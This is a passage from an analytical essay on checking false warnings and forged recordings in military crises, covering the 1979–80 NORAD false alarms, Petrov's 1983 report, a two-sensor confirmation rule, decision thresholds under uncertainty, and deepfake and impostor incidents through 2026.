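On 28 May 1980, shortly before the June alarms, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to react. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter, gives a minute-by-minute account of the longer alarm on 3 June.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, then quickly 200 |
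| Under 2 | SAC orders its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and its duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Soon afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 intercontinental missiles that have already landed, and the conference becomes a threat assessment |
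| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. Only the first would have been much help in November, because the simulation had been designed to look like an attack.

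By the time the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference, nobody believed the missiles were real. He used it to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But when such a conference was called, the procedures required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. The plane took off after NORAD confirmed there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours.

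The fault was in a small computer that prepared NORAD's messages to the other posts. NORAD continuously sent dummy messages to show that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty circuit replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they never showed the false missiles, and NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending.

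Engineers installed a program to detect the error if it recurred. On the afternoon of 6 June, while they were running the computers in the same configuration to find the cause, the error recurred and the program failed to detect it. SAC's crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. Brown told Carter that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers. Investigators blamed a 46-cent circuit, but in July Brown reported that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests.

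The changes were mostly simple. The line-check messages no longer looked like warnings, and a new screen let NORAD's staff see what went out. Programs now compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it, rather like checking a file's hash. This would have caught the June fault, which corrupted messages on the way out, but not November's simulation, which was already in the system. According to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), the command posts also kept a secure telephone line permanently open so that people could talk to each other and overrule a false display. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), records that SAC would no longer raise its readiness until NORAD had expressed some confidence in a warning or the data had come directly from the sensors.

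### Petrov and the satellites of 1983

In all these cases, the American sensors were right and the computers behind them were wrong. But on 26 September 1983, the error came from the sensors, when Soviet early-warning satellites reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the bunker near Moscow that received their data, told his superiors it was a false alarm. A direct line from the satellites would only have repeated the mistake, so the Soviet Union needed a second kind of sensor.

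The American false alarms were recorded in memoranda written within days. The Soviet one became public only in the 1990s, when the retired general Yury Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, described it. The evidence that the satellites gave a false alarm and that Petrov reported it as false therefore comes from Petrov and Votintsev, who served at different levels of the same chain of command. The usual explanation, that the satellites registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust, comes from participants' later descriptions of the Soviet investigation.

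Petrov's reasons are known only from his own later statements, which Global Issues, like most accounts, relies on. He said that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence when he made his first report, because missiles that had just left the United States would not yet have come into view of Soviet radars. He admitted in interviews that he had not been certain. He also said that he was reprimanded for not filling in the log during the alarm, so a record made at the time might not help much in checking his account.

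It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov. When a citizens' group honoured him in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither country could have decided to launch nuclear weapons on data from a single system, because radars, satellites and intelligence reports would all have had to agree. The mission had an interest in saying so. If it was right, the Soviet Union had a similar rule, and if Petrov had reported the attack as real, his superiors would still have waited for the radars, but in far greater alarm.

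### Why two kinds of sensor are hard to fool

Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket motor to an infrared camera, but radar would detect no solid object heading for Moscow. Radar can detect a dead rocket falling out of orbit on a worrying path, but no satellite will have detected its launch. There is no particular reason to expect an accident that fools one sensor to fool the other, so a radar report is more useful to the commander than another video. A deceiver would have to produce both the heat and the moving object at the right times, or break into two separate systems.

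A month before the November alarm, Odom saw the kind of mistake a radar makes. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), he describes joining a conference call at four in the morning on 3 October. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the procedures, the duty officer should have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered calling them but decided not to, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Two days later, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, Odom (1979) wrote that a falling Soviet object seemed a less likely cause than it had at first, and that the cause might never be known. Hart and Goldwater's report a year later nevertheless attributes the false warning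 to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

Even when both kinds of sensor correctly report a launch, analysts can misjudge where the missile is going until they have tracked more of its flight. On 14 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles near the Kuril Islands for training. The possible landing points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when the missiles came down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

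### Where the rule breaks

**Shared software and displays.** The rule requires different sensors, but their reports can still pass through the same computer. Only the satellites and the newer coastal radars sent data directly to all four command posts. The large northern radars reported to NORAD alone, which passed on the results. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles credited to those radars, its officers could not check the radar data directly. They had to ask NORAD and rely on the satellites having reported no attack. If all the direct lines had also run through the faulty computer, the screen could have shown both kinds of sensor reporting an attack that neither had detected.

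Using separate programs at each post reduces this danger but creates a smaller one, because two commanders could receive different counts during a real attack and waste time working out which was right. In 1985, GAO told Congress that the command computers did not process data identically and that false events had not stopped.

An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to arrive. The northern radars could give about 15 minutes' warning, so confirmation might come only halfway through the flight. A missile from a submarine offshore left much less time. On the call of 3 October, Odom heard NORAD repeating "we have high confidence in the system" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He wrote that he could have connected the President at once, but the data were uncertain.

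SAC dealt with this by letting one unconfirmed warning trigger steps it could reverse. Brown defends the practice in *False Missile Alerts* (1980). In earlier decades, some bombers were always in the air, but by 1980 they waited on the ground, so crews had to start their engines on any warning, even one unlikely to be real. Retaliation needed many more decisions by senior people. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, reassured the Secretary of State that the computer performed only a "burglar alarm function" and had no direct role in decisions to retaliate.

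But Soviet sensors might detect the American precautions, which would be real. In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, and an official could not assure them that it would not. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already complained to Carter about the November alarm. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign, and the American reply called it inaccurate. But Brezhnev had claimed, among other things, that nobody had reported the incident to Carter, and Carter's own note on Brown's report shows that nobody had done so at the time. Brezhnev's claim resembled an E1 report in the Admiralty system, meaning a confirmed report from an unreliable source.

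The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticisms the National Security Archive summarises, doubts that people would be such reliable safeguards in a crisis. He suggests that if a false warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious tension, nervous officers might have launched the bombers. Bruce Blair, another critic, argues that late-1970s plans to launch missiles while under attack weakened the requirement to confirm the attack first.

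The two-sensor rule suits ballistic missiles, which leave a hot plume and climb high enough for distant radars to track them. A cruise missile flies low on a small engine, so neither kind of sensor may detect it until late. A glider launched by a rocket produces the plume but then stays below the radar's horizon for much of its flight. An enemy could also destroy the radars. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy much of the ground-based system early in a war. If officers insisted on radar confirmation after losing the radars, they would never accept any warning.

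Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the controllers who handled the June alarms so well could have coped with a real attack that followed a stream of false data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would cause people to ignore a true one. An enemy might therefore gain more by inserting obvious errors than by faking an attack perfectly. The introduction to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a recent collection of essays, notes that armed forces now have a reason to degrade the data on which their opponents' AI systems depend.

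### An equivalent rule for leaked recordings

For a leaked video, the equivalent rule would require at least one sign of the same event that comes from a different physical process and reaches the commander without passing through the leaker's hands or the same software. The radar aircraft over the border road would satisfy this, but a forensic report on the video would not, because the examiner is still studying the leaker's file. A satellite picture that arrived in the same bundle as the video would also fail. Like the northern radar count on SAC's screen, it would appear to come from a second sensor but would have reached the commander through the same channel as the first.

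Missile warning officers also know what the second sensor should detect and when, so they can draw a conclusion if it detects nothing. The commander's staff could do the same by writing down, before they look, which sensor covers the road, whether it is working, and by what time it should have picked up the column.

A voice recording is harder to check with a second kind of sensor. Suppose someone leaks a telephone call in which a general orders missile launchers to the border. Speaking leaves nothing for a radar or a satellite to detect. The service may have its own record that the two telephones were connected at that hour, but this would show only that the men talked. A forger who knew about a genuine call could invent new words for it. Fuel lorries arriving at the garrison would be better evidence that the launchers were about to move, though they would not prove that the general had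 given the recorded order.

The staff should therefore apply the rule to the claim the commander needs to act on. If he wants to know whether the launchers are coming, he can look for them without settling whether the call is authentic. If he wants to accuse the general in public, he needs to know whether the general said those words, and there may be no second sensor for that unless another person on the call confirms them or someone else recorded the call separately.

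An opponent could also exploit a strict version of the rule. He could plan in closed rooms, knowing that the commander would ignore any recording that leaked from them. He could jam the radar on the night his launchers moved, so that it couldn't confirm a bystander's genuine video. The staff should then count the jamming as evidence that launchers moved, since somebody had a reason to blind the radar. But a deceiver might also jam it to make an empty road look busy.

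## How to decide before authenticity is settled

The two-sensor rule specifies what officers should wait for, but the commander must also decide what to do in the meantime. His staff may never find out who made the phone video, and his aircraft are parked in rows within range of the launchers it shows. There is only a 21% chance that the launchers are moving, but whether he should ignore them depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

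### The action threshold

If the commander acts and the launchers are not moving, he loses L compared with doing nothing. If he does nothing and they are moving, he loses M compared with acting. Let p be the probability that they are moving. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × L and doing nothing costs p × M. Acting is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to:

act if p is greater than L / (L + M)

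Suppose he could disperse his aircraft to other airfields. Dispersing them needlessly would waste fuel and a day's training, a loss he counts as 1. If he left them in rows and the launchers were coming, the average loss would be nine times as large. The threshold for dispersing is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, so at 21% he should disperse them.

He could also bomb the column. If there are no launchers, he has attacked a neighbour for nothing and may have started a war, a loss he rates at 9. If he holds back and the launchers are real, he loses 1, because he can still shelter his forces and strike later. With these losses, he should bomb only if he is more than 90% sure the launchers are real. He is less sure than that, so he should not bomb.

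Only the ratio of L to M matters, so each row of this table can use its own units. The figures are illustrative.

| Action | L | M | Threshold | At 21% (video alone) | At 83% (video and radar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send crews to their aircraft | 1 | 49 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Disperse the aircraft | 1 | 9 | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Move troops to the border | 1 | 1 | 50% | No | Yes |
| Bomb the column | 9 | 1 | 90% | No | No |

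The commander does not need exact loss estimates to decide. A probability of 21% is odds of about one to four, so dispersing the aircraft makes sense if leaving them exposed to a real column would do at least four times as much harm as dispersing them needlessly. Most officers could judge that without a calculation.

He may not need an exact probability either. From the video alone, the two officers who disagreed about the likelihood of forgery put the chance of a real column at 83% and 21%. Either estimate justifies dispersing the aircraft but not bombing, so their disagreement affects only the decision about the troops.

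The losses and the probability have to concern the same event, which is easy to get wrong when deciding on a strike. Even if the launchers are 83% likely to be moving, perhaps only one such column in five goes on to fire. The chance of an attack is then about 17%, and if the strike is meant to prevent an attack, that is the figure to compare with the threshold.

The possibility of forgery also changes the losses. On the earlier figures, if the launchers are not moving, the video is a forgery 180 times out of 189, so somebody is almost certainly trying to make the commander act. If the forger wants troops at this border because he plans to attack at another, moving them does far more harm than wasting fuel. Raising L for the troops from 1 to 3 raises the threshold for moving them to 75%. Dispersing the aircraft helps a forger much less, and may even spoil his plans.

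### What another hour is worth

The radar aircraft could search the road within an hour. If the commander disperses now, he loses 1 if there is no column. The chance of that is 79%, so his average loss is 0.79.

If he waits for the radar and does what it indicates, it will miss a real column one time in ten, which adds 21% × 10% × 9, or 0.19, to his expected loss. It will also raise a false alarm one time in twenty, which adds 79% × 5% × 1, or 0.04. The total is 0.23, so the radar reduces his expected loss by 0.56, more than half the loss from a needless dispersal.

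This assumes nothing happens during the hour. Waiting is not worthwhile if more than about a third of the danger from a real column comes before the radar results arrive. The commander can reduce that danger by sending the crews to their aircraft while he waits, so that they can leave within minutes.

The radar result alone would not lead him to strike. A positive result would raise his belief to 83%, still below the 90% he needs, and a negative one would lower it. Another check is worth waiting for only if some possible result would change what he does, so before ordering one, his staff should ask what he would do after each result. For the strike, they would need both a positive radar result and a sharp image that shows launchers rather than bridge sections.

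### Seven steps

The staff can turn this reasoning into a procedure.

| Step | For the launcher video |
|---|---|
| Fix in advance what evidence each action needs | A list on file: an unconfirmed report is enough to disperse, but a strike needs radar and a sharp image |
| Record the first grade | F6 at six o'clock, with the grader's name |
| Ask who gains if the recording is false | A neighbour who wants troops drawn to this border, or activists who want foreign help |
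| Seek a different kind of evidence | The radar aircraft |
| Contact the person or government shown, by a known channel | The neighbour's duty officer, on the existing border line |
| Take reversible steps first | Crews to their aircraft, then dispersal |
| Write down what would change the judgement | If the radar is working and has found nothing by eight, the aircraft return |

The list comes first because people under pressure adjust their standards to the evidence they have. In August 1964, Johnson and McNamara were discussing what to bomb before the destroyers had reported a torpedo. If they had already agreed that retaliation required physical evidence or a confirmed sighting, Herrick's doubts would have put the decision on hold. No list covers every case, so the commander must be able to depart from it, but should record why.

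The first grade needs to be in writing because a clip becomes more convincing with repetition. Kamali and colleagues cite research showing that encountering a false claim even once makes it seem more accurate later, and that a falsehood can keep influencing people after they accept a correction. By nine o'clock, everyone in the headquarters will have watched the launchers many times. If the grade has risen from F6 to F3, the commander can use the record to ask what new information raised it.

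The staff should work out who gains before they discuss whether the column exists, because the answer affects both the chance of a forgery and the damage each action would do.

Analysts can apply the two-sensor rule from missile warning to a leaked recording by looking for a different kind of evidence. Searching the internet for more about the clip is a poor substitute, because Kamali and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people who searched online to check false stories became more likely to believe them. A satellite operator can do better. According to AFP, the operator Vantor used its own pictures to confirm that images that circulated in 2026 and appeared to show the terminal at Niamey airport in Niger on fire were fake.

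Reversible steps let the commander act on weak evidence without staking much on it. But if the neighbour sees his aircraft take off, it may take precautions too, as American officials feared the Soviets would in 1980. He should prefer steps that look defensive, and tell the neighbour about them.

The last step guards against a theory that can be made to fit any result, like the theory of Iraq's hidden laboratories. If analysts had written beforehand that an impassable wall at the site would count against the source, they would have found it harder to explain the wall away in 2001. The staff can also use the note to check when to stand down, which people tend to forget once an alert has begun.

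### Calling back

The easiest check is often to call the person in the recording. This works only if staff place the call themselves, using a number they already had, because a forger controls any number or link in his own message. A familiar voice no longer proves much about who is speaking.

An introduction from someone trustworthy is not enough either. In November 2026, a 17-minute video circulated online of three OpenAI executives who handle national security discussing possible military AI for Ukraine. They thought they were talking to Rustem Umerov, a senior Ukrainian official. The caller, who kept his face hidden, was one of two Russian pranksters, Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov. The pranksters told the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 that a Ukrainian official in San Francisco, whom they had also fooled, had offered to arrange the meeting (*两名俄罗斯人冒充乌情报局长，与OpenAI高管对话，大谈提供军事AI可能*, 2026).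 The executives trusted the official's introduction, much as a grader might give a clip a B because a B-rated ally forwarded it.

The same pair had reached a head of state at a more dangerous moment, the night in November 2022 when a missile landed in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Between conversations with other leaders, President Andrzej Duda took a call from a man posing as Emmanuel Macron. They talked for seven and a half minutes, and Duda said he did not want a war with Russia and was being extra careful. His office later confirmed the call. The caller only wanted Duda to talk, but he could have claimed that France had proof of a deliberate Russian attack. Duda's staff could have prevented the deception by hanging up and calling the Élysée Palace.

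A call-back is most useful when the person at the other end has no reason to lie. An ally will readily confirm that its minister did not leave a message. If the commander rings the neighbour's duty officer about the launchers, he will probably hear a denial either way, so the denial should hardly change his estimate. The officer might still offer something the commander can check, such as stopping the lorries in an open field where a drone can see them. The call also lets the commander explain why his aircraft are about to take off.

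Calling the neighbour has a drawback if it reveals how the commander knows. Asking about a public video gives nothing away, but asking about a column that only his radar has seen would show the neighbour what the radar can detect.

### Three episodes from 2025

In December 2025, after a small earthquake in northern England, a social media account posted an AI-generated image showing severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, stopped trains until staff had inspected the bridge. Kamali and colleagues report that this delayed 32 services.

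Network Rail "treated it like any unsolicited and unconfirmed report", according to Hendy's *Railways* (2025), a written answer to Parliament by the rail minister. It followed its usual rules for suspending trains and sending out inspectors while it looked for confirmation from drivers, cameras and sensors that monitor its structures.

Stopping the trains was right, even though the picture of the broken bridge was fake. If a train on a broken bridge would do 10,000 times as much harm as the delays, stopping trains is justified when the chance that the bridge is broken exceeds 0.01%. An anonymous picture posted just after an earthquake easily puts the chance above that. Nobody had to settle whether the picture was authentic, because an inspector could look at the bridge.

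The incident also showed that anyone can stop trains with a picture that takes minutes to make. Network Rail could demand more evidence before it stops them, but then it would sometimes run trains towards real damage. Checking faster is better, because a camera on the bridge shortens the delay from a false alarm without making Network Rail more likely to miss real damage.

In the summer of 2025, somebody used AI to impersonate the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio. The impostor tried to reach at least three foreign ministers, a US senator and a governor by text, voicemail and the messaging app Signal, according to Lee (2025), *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*. An official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". The department warned all its embassies and consulates in a cable on 3 July, and advised foreign governments too.

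The targets could easily check, because a foreign minister can ask the American embassy whether Rubio left a message. An earlier impostor, who posed as the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, appeared to have obtained the contacts in her personal phone. Some of the people he called heard a voice like hers, but the calls did not come from her number. Anyone who called her usual number would have discovered the deception at once, unless the impostor also controlled her phone.

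The hoax failed, but the only known attempts are those that someone noticed and reported. A minister who had given away something useful would have had good reason to keep quiet.

**India and Pakistan.** In May 2025, India struck targets in Pakistan and the two nuclear-armed states fought for several days. A video spread in which Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to regretfully confirm the loss of two JF-17 fighters. Chatterjee (2025) consulted Hany Farid and reported in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* that the voice was AI-generated and did not match Chaudhry's lips. By then, news outlets had published the supposed admission and later deleted their reports, according to the Indian fact-checkers at Alt News.

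The forger had faked a government's statement against its own interest, a kind of evidence that analysts rightly value. Castro's complaint about American aircraft was convincing in 1962 because he had no wish to help Washington. But such a statement is strong evidence only if the government made it, and a forger can now fake a recording of a spokesman. Editors could have checked whether the military's press office had published the briefing on its own channels, and then asked the office whether the briefing had taken place. A denial of the losses would have meant little, but the office would have found it hard to deny a briefing that journalists had attended.

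Other broadcasters misled people without AI. On 7 May, the Indian channel Aaj Tak showed missile launches that it described as Indian strikes on Bahawalpur, Pakistan. Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026) traced the footage to an October 2023 news report about Israeli airstrikes. Asking for a second kind of evidence would have protected an officer from both the old footage and the deepfake.

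### Fakes that reached officials in 2026

Fake war footage multiplied during the American and Israeli war with Iran. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) describes false drone footage and satellite images that often reached millions of people. DW reports that doctored satellite images also appeared during the India-Pakistan fighting, but that experts found them far more widespread in this war.

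At least one forgery reached the American president. According to the Trump administration's *Remarks During a Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), the official transcript for 16 March, Donald Trump said he had seen the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln on fire. He phoned a general, who told him that nobody had fired at the ship. Trump called it his "first glimpse of AI and what they've done with it".

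The call was a good check because the general's information came from the ship and not from the internet. But the president appears to have seen the video before anyone told him it was false. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had denied on 1 March that missiles had hit the carrier, according to PolitiFact, but a public denial does not necessarily reach the person who has to decide.

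In the same remarks, Trump said that Iran's explosive "kamikaze" boats did not exist either. *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (Cai, 2026) points out that Reuters had verified images of such boats apparently attacking two tankers near the Iraqi port of Basra, with at least one death. Trump had checked the fire with a general but gave no sign of having checked the boats. A person who has just been fooled may reject genuine recordings too readily, so the liar's dividend can affect even an official with access to excellent intelligence.

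Five months later, late on 30 August, Trump himself posted AI-generated clips of explosions with the words "Kharg island being blown to smithereens!!!" The United States and Iran had exchanged fire hours earlier, for the first time in a month, and Kharg had handled about 90% of Iran's oil exports before the war. Reuters could not tell at first whether the post was a threat or news of an attack, according to *Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'* (Stewart and Lawder, 2026). The White House and the Pentagon did not immediately respond.

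The account was genuine, and its owner was one of the few people who would know of an attack, so a grader might have given the post a good letter grade. Detection software flagged the footage as probably synthetic, but that did not show whether bombers were on their way. Iran could settle the question by asking people on the island. The head of its national oil company said work there had not stopped for a moment, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran says Kharg oil hub remains operational after Trump AI video* (2026).

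Iran had threatened devastating attacks on its Gulf neighbours if the United States struck its oil facilities (Hafezi and Lawder, 2026, *Trump vows to hit Iran hard after first exchanges of fire*). An Iranian commander with orders to retaliate and no way to contact Kharg would have been in a dangerous position. Vice President JD Vance later said that Trump had been "sending a message". A private channel between the two governments could have made that message clear in minutes.

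### Dumbacher's warning about nuclear decisions

The most serious version of this danger is a leader who launches nuclear weapons because of a fake. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, December 2025), Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes two ways this could happen. An AI system that interprets warning data might report a nonexistent attack, and officers used to trusting software might not question it. Or a deepfake might spread through public media and lead a president to misread real events, for example by taking a Russian missile test for the start of an attack.

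Her argument depends on how few checks a president faces before launching nuclear weapons. American law lets him order their use without consulting anyone. Both the United States and Russia can launch while enemy missiles are still in flight, which leaves minutes to judge a warning. Officials trying to confirm a warning may look at social media and foreign news as well as satellite data. The president also sees videos on his phone that no analyst has checked.

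She wants governments to keep AI out of early warning and nuclear command, and to keep human operators reporting incoming missiles. She thinks only verified, unaltered data should reach the emergency conference calls. She suggests that the law might require a president to consult congressional leaders before a first strike, or set aside time for intelligence staff to validate the information. She argues that accuracy should come before speed because American forces could retaliate after absorbing an attack.

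The threshold formula supports her last point. M includes only what a president would lose by waiting, not all the harm a nuclear attack would do, so the scale of that harm doesn't by itself justify launching on the slightest suspicion. If enough submarines would survive to retaliate, he loses little by waiting, while launching on a false warning would start the war he fears. For a country whose weapons might not survive a first strike, M is larger and the threshold lower, so fakes are more dangerous to it.

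She also wants better crisis communications, and writes that Washington has a hotline to Moscow but not to Beijing. The American and Chinese defence ministries have in fact had a telephone link since 2008, but it helps only when both sides are willing to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

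There are good reasons to doubt that a deepfake alone could cause a nuclear launch. A fake video of missiles leaving their silos produces no heat for satellites to detect and no radar track, so the warning system would show no launch. Her two examples of political deepfakes also did little damage. In 2022, a deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainians to put down their weapons, but they kept fighting. In 2023, a deepfake of Vladimir Putin announced a full mobilisation, which misled some people but caused no troop movements.

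No government is publicly known to have used force because of a deepfake. The nearest precedent, from December 2016, did not involve AI. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read an invented news story about an Israeli nuclear threat and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. He did nothing more, but he had responded publicly without a call-back to check the story.

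The clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If ten fakes had reached leaders in a crisis and none had caused an attack, the chance of a fake causing one could still be as high as about 26%, since at that rate ten in a row would be harmless 5% of the time. Governments also have strong reasons to hide the occasions when a fake nearly caused an attack.

A fake is more likely to matter by making an ambiguous warning look worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer puts the chance that an attack is under way at one in a thousand, and that a strange radar track is fifty times as likely in an attack as otherwise. The track raises his estimate to about 5%. If he has just watched a deepfake that he wrongly thinks makes an attack ten times as likely, the same track raises his estimate to about 33%. Each sensor has worked normally, and the two-sensor rule would help only if he also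 insisted on a second sensor before believing the first.

Better detectors would help only partly, because the officer has to suspect the video before he tests it. In *Pyrite or Panic*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Wilde (2025) favours institutional safeguards over digital ones. Dumbacher's validation period and the call to the general are both institutional safeguards, and they also work against misdated footage and bad translations.

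### When waiting is the mistake

Strict rules can cause missed warnings. In 1962, while the CIA's August rule barred publication of unchecked reports of Cuban missile bases, more than four weeks passed between the first good sighting of a missile convoy and the flight that confirmed it. An enemy who knows that his opponent waits for a second sensor can also plan to finish before the confirmation arrives.

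The remedy is to set a separate standard of evidence for each action. In Cuba, analysts needed less evidence to request a flight than to publish a report, and a flight eventually found the missiles. A commander can move his aircraft on a 10% chance that a recording is genuine. Only a strike has to meet the strict standard, because a mistake there would be hardest to undo.

Every check also needs a deadline and a default action to take if the deadline passes. For example, if the radar has not reported by eight o'clock, for whatever reason, the aircraft leave as a precaution. An enemy who jams the radar then gains nothing and may trigger the departure he hoped to delay.

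Protective steps make waiting less dangerous. Once the aircraft have dispersed, the launchers have fewer targets, so the commander loses less by not bombing the launchers first. If this halves M for the strike from 1 to 0.5, the threshold rises from 90% to about 95%.

A low threshold gives an enemy a different opportunity, which is to post a false video every week so that the commander keeps dispersing his aircraft until his crews are exhausted. The commander will raise his estimate of how often the enemy posts forgeries. If he thinks the enemy would post such a video on half the mornings when no launchers are moving, the next video leaves his belief that launchers are moving at just under 10%, and he does not disperse. The enemy can then move real launchers openly, even if people on the road film them.

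The commander can avoid this only by relying less on videos as they become less informative. If he expects a campaign of fakes, he should watch the road with a drone or radar and launch his aircraft based on its reports. This costs less than repeated alerts, and posting fake clips does not make the drone or radar less useful.

A commander who is 83% sure that the launchers are real does not bomb, but he still accepts some losses. The launchers will be real in 83 of every 100 such cases, and his critics will say that he hesitated. In the other 17, he would have bombed an empty road or a load of bridge sections in a country that had done nothing to him. He assigned a loss of 9 to a mistaken strike and 1 to a missed one, so over 100 cases the total loss would be 17 × 9, or 153, if he always struck and 83 if he always held back.
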